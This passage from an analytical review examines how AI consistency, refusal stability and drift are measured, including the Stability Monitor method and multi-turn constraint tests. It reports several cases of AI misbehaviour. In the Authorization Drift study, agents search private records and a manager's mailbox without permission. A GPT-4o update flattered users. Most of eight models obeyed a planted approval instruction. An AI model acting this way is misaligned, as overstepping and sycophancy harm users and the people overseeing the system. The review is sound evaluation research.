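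Overall accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points between the original wordings and the full set, but results on individual questions changed more. The team measured these changes with a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings. The rate reached 23.1 per cent for a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model's accuracy was 16.9 per cent by either method, because as many results changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The stronger GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 3.1 per cent on grade-school mathematics, and its accuracy moved by 0.4 points.

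Many of these mismatches are not contradictions. On the factual benchmarks, replies were classed as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but it was right on 1.1 per cent of the original wordings and 0.6 per cent by majority. Correct answers can therefore account for at most 1.7 points of the mismatch. The remaining 20 points or so must be changes between a wrong answer and no answer, where the model does not make conflicting claims. The measure also misses some contradictions, because two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect".

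If a rewording changes the question, a model should change its answer, and counting that as a contradiction inflates the rate. Faghih and colleagues repeated the grade-school mathematics test with a stricter filter that also required approval from a second judge, GPT-5, and concluded that their findings held. They did hold for the weakest model, whose mismatch rate was 18.8 per cent against 17.7 before, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7 to 1.4. Chance may explain part of these changes, since each involves perhaps a dozen questions and the stricter filter also left fewer versions of each question. Still, a few bad pairs barely affect a rate of 18 per cent but can account for much of a rate of 3 per cent, so testers have to check the pairs more carefully when the model is better.

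### Complaints in 36 styles

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether the way people write changes how a model settles their complaints. The main test used 1,000 complaints from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, which combined signs of the writer's age, education, social status and home area. The models were told to preserve every fact. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary remedy. These were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Jev, which gives a probability for each option.

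GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money on two versions of the same complaint 3.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5-mini 6.3 per cent, and Jev 2.6 to 3.3 per cent. If each complaint deserves one decision, at least 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money were wrong, and at least about 3.2 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. The share of complaints whose 36 versions did not all receive the same decision is much larger, at 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 22.9 per cent for GPT-5-mini, though it is calculated from the same decisions.

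The pairwise rates are low partly because the systems seldom awarded money, and a system that never did would have a contradiction rate of zero. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6 per cent of cases. If it had made awards at random at that rate, two versions would have differed 15.7 per cent of the time, about four times its actual contradiction rate.

Writers who sounded older, better educated or better off did slightly better on average, but every gap between groups in the rate of monetary awards was below half a percentage point. A contradiction rate counts changes in both directions, which cancel out in an average. Priest also measured how far Jev's probabilities moved between two scorings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring the same text twice moved them by 0.021, and reversing the order of the options moved them by 0.058. Two rewrites in the same social style differed by 0.091 and two in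 different styles by 0.092, so the writer's apparent background added almost nothing to the effect of rewording.

A model told to preserve the facts when rewriting a complaint may still change them. Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare the rewrites of 40 complaints with the originals without seeing the decisions. Claude flagged an important change of fact in 3.3 per cent of rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7 per cent. Both caught at least 98 per cent of the changes that Priest planted as a check, but on the ordinary rewrites they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These results therefore do not establish how many rewrites altered a fact.

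Suspect rewrites may not affect the contradiction rate much. When Priest removed every rewrite that either auditor had flagged or that changed a dollar amount, the rate on those complaints fell only from 5.0 to 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3 to 3.0 per cent for Jev. The Jev estimate is imprecise, so the effect could be much larger, and Priest does not rule this out.

### Emotional appeals

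Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found that irrelevant content hardly changed models' decisions. They asked eight models to make decisions under explicit rules in healthcare, finance and education. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680, so the right decision is to refuse. One version adds a vivid account of the applicant's hardship. Another adds a passage of similar length about something neutral, such as a botanical garden. A third raises the score to 700, which makes approval the right decision.

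The emotional stories changed approval rates by a Cohen's h of 0.003, against 0.3 to 0.8 in comparable studies of people. Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions. For approval rates near 50 per cent, 0.003 is about 0.15 of a percentage point and 0.3 is about 15 points. The stories still had a negligible effect when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore them. Nor were the models simply repeating themselves, since they responded properly to changed evidence 82.2 per cent of the time. (In the remaining cases, a model that stuck to its first decision was consistent and wrong.)

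Two differences between the studies help reconcile this result with Priest's. Chun and Elkins gave their models a threshold to apply, while Priest's systems had to judge what a complaint deserved, so wording had more room to affect their decisions. The two figures also measure different things. Cohen's h is calculated from the net change in approvals, so it would be zero if the stories turned ten refusals into approvals and ten approvals into refusals. Priest's net gaps between groups were also close to zero. Chun and Elkins define a separate flip rate that counts changes in either direction, and this is the figure to compare with Priest's 2.6 to 6.3 per cent.

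They limit their claim to rule-bound tasks, and seven of their eight models followed a planted instruction to approve the application regardless. Aithos' blog post *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* tested a looser scenario, where a model could choose whether to break the law. It reports a spread of 45 percentage points between versions that differed in details such as a company's name. A spread compares the two most extreme versions, so it tends to grow as a tester tries more versions.

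### Refusals and faulty judges

Safety testers check whether a model refuses the same harmful request every time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models. Each prompt was run at four temperatures, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each, giving 20 replies per prompt from each model. A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of prompts produced more than one kind of reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share across seeds was 9.5 per cent at temperature 0 and 19.6 per cent at temperature 1.

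These shares support Larsen's main point that one test per prompt is too few, but they are less suitable as contradiction rates. They count every prompt with any variation in 20 replies, pool temperatures that no single product would use together, and treat a change from refusal to a partial answer the same as a change to full compliance. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for song lyrics or passages from books, where a partial answer may be reasonable.

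Gemma 3 12B was the steadiest of the four models and refused the smallest share of harmful prompts (78.5 per cent). Qwen3 8B refused the largest share (92.5 per cent) and had the highest share of prompts with mixed replies. A buyer who assumed the steadiest model was the safest would have picked the one that refused least, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

The choice of judge model also affects the measured rate. On Llama 3.1 8B's replies, the share of prompts with mixed results appears to have dropped from 32 to 27.3 per cent when Larsen replaced one judge model with another. The two judges gave the same label to 89 per cent of the 35,040 replies Larsen used to compare them.

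*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether processing a request alongside others changed a model's refusals. Automatic scoring flagged 63 apparent changes, but a human reviewer found that only 17 were genuine. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as failing to recognise a reworded refusal. Correcting them cut the estimated rate of changed responses from about 0.5 per cent to 0.16 per cent. The exact proportion of false changes may not carry over to other tests, because one reviewer made all the decisions and the three models were small.

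A judge model can also give conflicting decisions on the same item. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute and found that the software never set its judge model's temperature. The judge therefore ran at the provider's default of 1.0, and borderline items switched between pass and fail on identical runs.

When a model rarely contradicts itself, even a fairly accurate judge can create more apparent contradictions than the model does. Suppose a model gives perfectly consistent yes-or-no answers and its judge misreads 5 per cent of them at random. The judge's readings of two answers then disagree whenever it misreads exactly one, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 per cent, of the time. Halving that rate would seem to show an error rate of almost 5 per cent in a model that may have made no errors. A tester can detect the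 problem by giving the judge the same replies twice.

### Questions that divide lawyers

In law, competent people often reach opposite answers from the same facts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from US federal appeals on which the judges had split. They changed the names, presented the best arguments for each side, and asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 chose each party at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. The models date from 2024, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as a guide to current products.

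A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same considerations differently. If the law really leaves both outcomes open, such a conflict does not prove an error, and halving the contradiction rate would not show that accuracy had improved. The conflict may still be a serious fault. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge who had settled a hard custody case by tossing a coin. Parents in such a case are entitled to a decision based on reasons, even if there are good reasons on both sides.

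If we treat the court's ruling as the right answer, stability made little difference to accuracy. Claude 3.5 agreed with the courts 52.9 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 53.9 per cent, although GPT-4o gave mixed answers to four times as many questions.

Two models can also each be consistent and still contradict each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. A pair of answers, one from each model, therefore conflicts about 96 per cent of the time. If the question had one right answer, at least 48 per cent of the two models' combined advice would be wrong, and their consistency would not show which model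 was wrong more often. The question may not have one right answer, since lawyers and economists have long disagreed about such breaches.

A strict definition of consistency can also produce alarming figures in legal tests. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025), written by the researcher who ran the tests, reports 1,000 runs per task on four models. On complex tasks, consistency was 97 to 100 per cent for multiple-choice knowledge questions, 17 to 61 per cent for legal analysis and below 26 per cent for research. The article describes consistent answers as ones that agree in both reasoning and outcome, so two memos that reach the same conclusion by different arguments would be inconsistent even if both were correct. A consistency of 17 per cent therefore does not mean that 83 per cent of pairs contradict each other.

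### Reversal under pushback

*Ask Again, Then Fail* (2023) tested whether models kept to their answers when a user followed up with open-ended, closed-ended or leading questions. Leading questions changed the most answers. The models are now old, but later work found the same weakness. According to the Rochester Institute of Technology press release *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, researchers had models produce true and false statements about 1,000 films and 1,000 novels, check those statements, and answer again after a nudge from a user. None of the models was completely consistent, and the nudges swayed some of them badly.

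On a question of fact, a reversal proves that one of the two answers was wrong, but not whether the user's objection made the answer better or worse. If a landlord's lawyer had quoted the housing code to New York's chatbot, the chatbot should have changed its answer about vouchers, yet a simple count of reversals would have given it a better score for keeping the wrong answer. Testers can avoid rewarding this by including some correct objections and by counting separately how often a model abandons a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one.

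### AIVO Standard's 27 per cent

Figures of this kind also appear in advice to executives. In December 2025 AIVO Standard, an organisation concerned with the governance of AI assistants, published *The Collapse of Trust in AI Assistants*, which reports 200 controlled tests of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Identical runs produced materially different answers in 61 per cent of the tests, the reasoning shifted in 48 per cent, the assistant disagreed with competing models in 34 per cent, and it contradicted itself in 27 per cent. These are AIVO's own figures, and the paper is on Zenodo, a repository that does not peer-review its contents.

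The reported 27 per cent of 200 tests is 54 tests. If the tests were independent, sampling error alone would put the underlying rate between about 21 and 33 per cent. The abstract does not define a contradiction, explain how it differs from a "materially different" answer, or state how many runs made up a test or who judged them. It lists silent model updates among the causes. Updates could explain changes between dates, which would be drift, but not two different answers from the same version. Missing audit trails, another listed cause, might stop a company from noticing a contradiction but cannot produce one.

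The abstract doesn't compare contradictions with any outcome, such as verified errors, bad purchases or money lost, so it offers no evidence that assistants with more contradictions did more harm. The contradiction rate it reports could also be consistent with very different error rates. If each test was a pair of answers to a question with one right answer, at least 13.5 per cent of the answers were wrong. If each test was ten runs of such a question, and one differing answer counted as a contradiction, the minimum is 2.7 per cent. The abstract also lists product comparisons among the assistants' uses, and two different laptop recommendations need not include a wrong answer.

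## Change over time: how drift is detected

A company that tests a model in March and relies on it in June assumes that the model has not changed, but it may have, even if the model's name and the company's own code are the same. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper addressed to a machine-learning conference, warns that models accessed over the internet can change while a researcher's code and prompts stay fixed, which makes published results hard to interpret. To detect drift, a tester has to show that behaviour differs more between two dates than between two runs on the same date.

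### What can change

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they change when the developer trains the model further or replaces it. A provider can also keep the weights and change how it serves them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists possible changes, including new hardware, different server software, different request routing, and quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory.

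Scores can also drift because of changes outside the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that product teams edit prompt templates and update the documents that a product searches, and that either can alter the product's behaviour without any visible change to the host application's code. An agent's tools can change too, and so can the test itself. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu warns that editing a judge model's prompt can shift an evaluation's conclusions. The score then drifts even though the product has not changed.

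Finally, the mix of users' requests may change, which researchers call data drift, or the right answers may change, which they call concept drift. For example, if New York repealed its rule on housing vouchers, a chatbot that had always given the right answer about it would start giving the wrong one without changing. A monitor that sends the same questions every day and compares the replies would miss both kinds of drift.

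A customer can rule out its own prompts and tools as causes of drift by keeping them fixed. It usually can't keep a hosted model's weights and servers fixed, or tell from outside which of the two has changed. The position paper therefore also asks providers to publish machine-readable logs of their changes.

### One attempt per day

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper says this suggests a silent change in infrastructure. That is possible, but an unchanged model with a 90 per cent chance of passing on any run would also give different results on two days 18 per cent of the time. Across ten such tasks, the chance that at least one result changes is about 86 per cent.

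Larger daily tests have the same difficulty if each question gets only one attempt. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models about 100 short tasks, such as identifying birds and decoding ciphers, between 17 and 31 August 2026. They ran most models daily and a few expensive ones less often. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lost to it on 23 and 26 August. The researchers take such swaps as evidence that performance varies meaningfully from day to day.

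The two models' average scores were 73 and 72 per cent. With about 100 tasks, chance alone could give each day's score a standard deviation of up to 4.4 percentage points, so two models this close would often swap ranks even if neither had changed. The actual noise is probably smaller, because a model passes some tasks every time and fails others every time. Running the tasks several times on one day would measure this noise fairly cheaply, at about $50 per complete run. No model's score rose or fell steadily over the two weeks.

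In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75 per cent, on the 26th and scored lower the next day. OpenAI announced on 29 July that it had altered the model after release, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the alteration may explain the fall. But chance would often produce the same pattern, because a model's best day was probably a lucky one and its score will usually be lower the next day.

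Scoring rules can also make other changes look like changes in ability. GardenBench counts any task that takes more than five minutes as failed, and Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8 per cent of its tasks. A busier server could therefore lower the model's accuracy without changing the answers it would have given with enough time.

### How Stability Monitor works

Leshin and colleagues built Stability Monitor to detect changes in a model service using only its replies. It sends a fixed set of prompts many times each, for a total of 800 requests of only a few tokens each. Software converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts usually lie close together. These embeddings, grouped by prompt, are the service's fingerprint at that moment.

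To compare two fingerprints, the monitor calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds them up. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent replies from the first date, and $Y$ and $Y'$ two from the second. The energy distance is

$$2E\lVert X-Y\rVert - E\lVert X-X'\rVert - E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

The first term measures how much replies from different dates differ. The other two terms subtract how much replies from the same date differ, which is the ordinary run-to-run variation.

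A yes-or-no question shows why the subtraction matters. Count yes as 1 and no as 0, and suppose the model says yes with probability $p$ on the first date and $q$ on the second. The formula reduces to $2(p-q)^2$. If the model says yes half the time on both dates, replies from different dates will differ half the time, and a tester who compared single replies might report a lot of drift. The energy distance is zero, because two replies from the same date differ just as often. If the model goes from saying yes 50 per cent of the time to 90 per cent, the distance is 0.32.

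With a limited number of replies, the estimated distance will rarely be exactly zero even if nothing has changed. The monitor therefore uses a permutation test to measure how large a distance chance can produce. For each prompt, it pools the replies from both dates, shuffles them, and splits them into two groups of the original sizes. It then recalculates the total distance, and repeats the whole process many times. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

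### Eighteen false alarms a year

Running a test like this every day with an alarm threshold of p < 0.05 will produce about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) if the model never changes. Testing every four hours would produce about 110. An engineer who investigates a few of these and finds nothing will probably start to ignore the alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of false alarms but make each test more likely to miss a small change.

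Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence across tests using e-values, which are numbers that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. A simple way to convert a p-value to an e-value is to calculate $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, so a p-value of 0.04 becomes 2.5 and one of 0.64 becomes about 0.63. The tester multiplies the e-values together and raises the alarm if the product reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in twenty, however many tests are run. Four p-values of 0.04 in a row would take the product to 39 and raise the alarm, whereas a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006.

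This guarantee holds only if each new result is a fair bet given the earlier ones. Stability Monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline until it declares a change, so a single unusual baseline could lower many p-values. Its false-alarm rate is therefore worth measuring as well as calculating.

In their controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues hosted a model themselves, let the monitor take a few hourly fingerprints, and then changed one thing. The monitor detected a different model family, a new version, different server software and quantization at the next fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. The monitor raised no false alarms, but a few hours without a change is too short to show how many it would raise in a year. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), which tests detectors of changes that break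 an agent's stored instructions, checks for false alarms more thoroughly. Its benchmark includes 49 pairs in which nothing changed and others with changes that should not matter.

Leshin and colleagues also monitored live services. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 at one provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm, while none did at Moonshot, the model's creator. The following month, the monitor flagged a change at a third provider, Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, which is good evidence that the monitor can detect real changes.

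The DeepInfra result is harder to interpret. If a provider spreads requests over several kinds of machine and the mix shifts from hour to hour, the distribution of replies differs between fingerprints even though nobody has updated anything. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to distinguish a change from a service that is always somewhat unstable. Moonshot's perfect results also do not show that its answers were better.

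### Same weights, different machines

*DriftBench* (Vitale, 2026) measured how much the serving system affects a model's answers when the weights and prompts stay the same. It collected 236,985 prompt–response pairs from 105 configurations, which combined five models, four kinds of chip, three serving frameworks (the software that runs the model) and three levels of numerical precision. Its main measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the answer changes between correct and incorrect, or between safe and unsafe, when the configuration changes.

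At temperature zero, flip rates averaged 16.7 per cent for mathematics, 8.0 per cent for safety prompts and 0.09 per cent for code. A team that tested only coding tasks after moving to new chips would have seen almost no drift. At a temperature of 0.7, the effect was 77 per cent smaller, with residual flip rates of 5.6 per cent for mathematics and 2.7 per cent for safety.

Vitale then fitted a statistical model to some configurations and applied it to others to test whether it could predict drift. The measure of success, $R^2$, is 1 when predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average.

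| Left out of the fitting | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| A kind of chip (B200) | 0.909 |
| A precision level (FP4) | 0.763 |
| A serving framework (SGLang) | 0.479 |
| A language model (Qwen) | 0.118 |

Vitale concludes that teams can predict the effects of new hardware and precision, but have to measure those of a new framework or model. The advice is sensible, though each figure in the table comes from leaving out a single example. The hardware result is also less impressive than it seems. Vitale's slides explain that the predictions work for an unfamiliar chip because the kind of chip hardly affects them, contributing less than 0.3 per cent of the statistical model's predictive importance.

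In a case study, Vitale examined a proposal to move Llama 3.1 8B to newer chips and lower precision. The model would have run 31 per cent faster, and the usual performance measures looked fine. But the responses to 124 of 520 safety prompts changed, 65 from safe to unsafe and 59 from unsafe to safe, and the upgrade did not go ahead. That was a net increase of six unsafe responses, or 1.15 percentage points. If changes in each direction were equally likely, a gap of six or more would be common, so these results don't show that the new system was less safe overall.

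The case for stopping the upgrade over 124 flips depends partly on how many prompts would have flipped between two runs on the old system, and on how accurately the replies were graded. In Kadadekar's study of batching, a human check found that most of the apparent changes in refusals were not real.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines almost the same statistic for any two versions of a system. If $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering or passing it to a person, the drift between versions is

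$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)].$$

*RADE* treats drift above zero as a reason to inspect the requests whose outcomes changed, since an update may have improved the responses. It also warns that the statistic misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. A chatbot that answered the voucher question wrongly before an update and correctly afterwards would have a drift of zero, because it answered both times.

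### New versions

The best-known study of drift, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared two versions of OpenAI's models from 2023. It found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers dropped from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, as Cummins-Mburu and colleagues recount. Many people took this as proof that the model was getting worse, but critics objected that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. A model's score on yes-or-no questions can fall sharply because it has stopped working through the problem before answering, or because it now tends to say no when unsure. It might still get the right answer if asked differently.

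Formatting can create the same illusion. GardenBench marks a correct answer wrong if the model adds an explanation that the prompt forbade, so an update that made a model wordier would look like a loss of knowledge. The failure would still be real for a company whose software can only read the bare answer.

The way a test is run can also hide a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on versions of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned (trained further) on different proportions of harmful material. The score of the version trained on 75 per cent harmful material shifted by 21 percentage points on questions about self-interest when it answered immediately, but by only 5 points when it could write 256 tokens of reasoning first. This was partly because reasoning pushed every version towards the top of the scale, which left little room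 for differences. A monitor that always allows reasoning could miss most of such a change, and users who turn reasoning off would still encounter it.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether safety and fairness scores carry over from one release to the next. They tested three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks, using the same 200 questions per benchmark and three prompt templates. Between one generation and the next, scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points, and 47.5 per cent of the changes were for the worse. The changes ranged from very small to very large.

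| Model line and benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, common misconceptions | 42.5 | 51.3 | 24.7 |
| Qwen, social bias | 40.7 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemma, social bias | 31.7 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Mistral, common misconceptions | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.0 |

An average of absolute changes is always above zero, so Fan and colleagues simulated what it would be if the models had not changed, and got 2.2 points. That simulation treats the three templates as independent tests, although they used the same questions. If the extra templates added no information at all, the figure would be about 3.9 points for a model that gets 60 per cent right, and the observed change would still be twice as large. (Reusing the questions for each generation reduces the noise, so the true figure may also be lower.)

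The sample is small, with 12 models, none larger than 12 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues modified four of the five benchmarks, and some of the newer models were larger than the ones they replaced. The results support the paper's narrow conclusion that a buyer should not assume one release's score applies to the next, but they don't show how much a large commercial model changes between versions.

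### Change for better or worse

A change detector measures how much a model's behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement. Two incidents in 2025 show how companies can miss a decline for quite different reasons.

In August and early September, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse. One fault sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, according to the company's public post-mortem that September. Users complained, but Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

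If misrouting had affected requests at random, a fingerprint of 800 requests would have included about six misrouted ones at the start and 128 in the worst hour. A monitor like Leshin and colleagues' would probably have missed the fault in its early stage, but might well have detected it at its peak if the wrong servers gave noticeably different replies to its short prompts.

On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In its account the following month, OpenAI wrote that its offline tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. A change detector would not have helped, since OpenAI had made the change itself. The company needed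 to measure sycophancy and give more weight to its testers' doubts.

A model can also do harm without changing. New York's chatbot told business owners that they could take their workers' tips. A drift monitor would have reported the service as stable as long as it kept giving that answer.

### Drift within one long task

A model's behaviour can change during a long conversation or task as it has more to take into account, even if its weights, servers and instructions stay the same. Comparing fingerprints from different dates won't reveal this change, because the fingerprints come from short prompts and the change appears only in the later stages of a conversation or task.

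Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, studied drift with puzzles about logic, scheduling and seating plans. The benchmark is called DRIFT-Bench, but at least four benchmarks from 2026 have that name, give or take punctuation and capitals, and they measure different things. In each of 816 test problems, a user adds one to three constraints per turn for four to ten turns, and the model has to give a complete answer each time. Software keeps a ledger of the constraints. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, then tests whether any answer could satisfy the whole ledger and whether the model's answer does.

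Kawada calls it a contradiction if no answer could satisfy the ledger, and drift if some answer could but the model's doesn't. For example, an assistant drifts if it confirms that Bob is not available on Tuesday and later schedules him for Tuesday. The ledger is still consistent, so a system that checks only the ledger won't detect the drift. The confirmation and the schedule do contradict each other in the wider sense used for contradiction rates, but a tester has to compare them to find out.

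Four open models received feedback on their errors and up to two chances to repair them. Of the errors that remained, 98 to 100 per cent were drift. Qwen3-8B, for example, had 3,970 errors left, none of them contradictions. Contradictions were rare partly because Kawada generated every puzzle to have a valid answer. A correctly kept ledger could therefore always be satisfied, and only a mistake in extracting the constraints could cause a contradiction. The result is thus weak evidence of how often models contradict themselves in ordinary conversation. The breakdown also covers only the method with repairs, because the necessary data were not recorded for the others.

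Accuracy fell steeply as the conversations went on. With repairs, Qwen3-8B was right 72 per cent of the time on the first turn and 6 per cent on the tenth, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b fell from 93 to 40 per cent. Most of this decline could come from the accumulation of constraints, although Kawada describes it as forgetting. An answer on the tenth turn has to satisfy roughly ten times as many constraints as one on the first. If each model were as likely to satisfy every turn's constraints as it was to satisfy the first turn's, and these chances were independent, accuracy on the tenth turn would be $0.72^{10}$, or 4 per cent, for Qwen3-8B and $0.93^{10}$, or 48 per cent, for gpt-oss-120b, which is close to the actual figures. Giving a model all the constraints in a single message would help to separate the two explanations.

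*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) uses another method to distinguish models that lose track of their constraints from models that remember them but violate them anyway. It asks a model to restate its constraints, and counts a case as "knows but violates" only if the restatement is at least 80 per cent accurate and the model's proposal still breaks or stretches a constraint. The two faults would need different remedies, because repeating the constraints might help a model that has lost track of them but would do little for one that can already restate them.

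Dropping an earlier commitment is sometimes correct. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) tests conversations in which users withdraw or replace a requirement partway through, so a model that kept its original commitments would get the answer wrong. A provider may also change the model during a conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* used one model for the early turns and another for the last, and found that success at following instructions changed by −8 to +13 percentage points.

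A more serious worry for agents is that they will exceed their authority during a task. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its permissions but that also offered an unauthorised shortcut. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft, with no instruction to do so and no attacker involved.

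The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92 per cent of its tasks, but only 40 per cent without overstepping. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 3 per cent of runs, largely because it completed only 27 per cent of its tasks and seldom got far enough to overstep. Cao and colleagues call overstepping "drift", but their measure counts any unauthorised action, even one at the very start of a task, so it records how often agents overstep, whether or not their behaviour has changed.

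Cao and colleagues kept a task only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. They note that these rates therefore do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. A person who audited 20 tasks judged that only 70 per cent could be completed within the rules, which suggests that some tasks were unfair. But for 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one model finished without overstepping, so most of the overreach was avoidable.

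The overall rates hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for every model. This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because 648 independent coin flips would vary about as much. The results for individual tasks are more convincing. On tasks where the three models that overstepped most did so at least once in four runs, they overstepped in about 83 to 86 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped at least once on 66 per cent of tasks, but would have done so on about 97 per cent if it had overstepped at random at its average rate. It overstepped on largely the same tasks each time, and a monitor that repeated the benchmark every month would find a rate close to 57 per cent and report no drift.

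## When agreement between answers predicts correctness

Many of a model's mistakes change from run to run, unlike Claude Sonnet 4.6's overstepping. If wrong answers vary while right answers match, agreement between runs is evidence that an answer is right, and a tester can measure agreement without an answer key. This is the strongest reason to use stability as a proxy for correctness, and studies have found that the proxy often works, within limits.

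### Why scattered errors help

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. Two independent runs both give the right answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. They give the same wrong answer with probability 6 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.06. If two runs agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.16 / 0.22, or 73 per cent. If three runs agree, it is 91 per cent.

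Now suppose that the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent. Two matching answers are then right only 31 per cent of the time, and three only 23 per cent, so agreement is evidence that the answer is wrong.

The difference between the two cases is how often wrong answers coincide. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is right on a question, and $C$ the chance that two of its wrong answers match. The chance that two matching answers are right is

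$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2C}.$$

This is higher than $p$ whenever $C < p/(1-p)$, and agreement is then evidence that the answer is correct. When $p$ is 0.4, the limit is 0.67. Six equally likely wrong answers give a $C$ of 0.17, which is below the limit, but a single possible wrong answer gives a $C$ of 1, which is above it. If the model is right more than half the time, agreement is always evidence of correctness, because the limit is above 1 and $C$ cannot exceed 1.

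The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a vendor has removed all run-to-run variation, the second answer always matches the first, so their agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured $C$ directly in two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Both have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off without changing the weights. Each model attempted 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The table gives the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched, with a range covering the two models.

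| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.16–0.22 | 0.25–0.59 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.30–0.38 | 0.49–0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |
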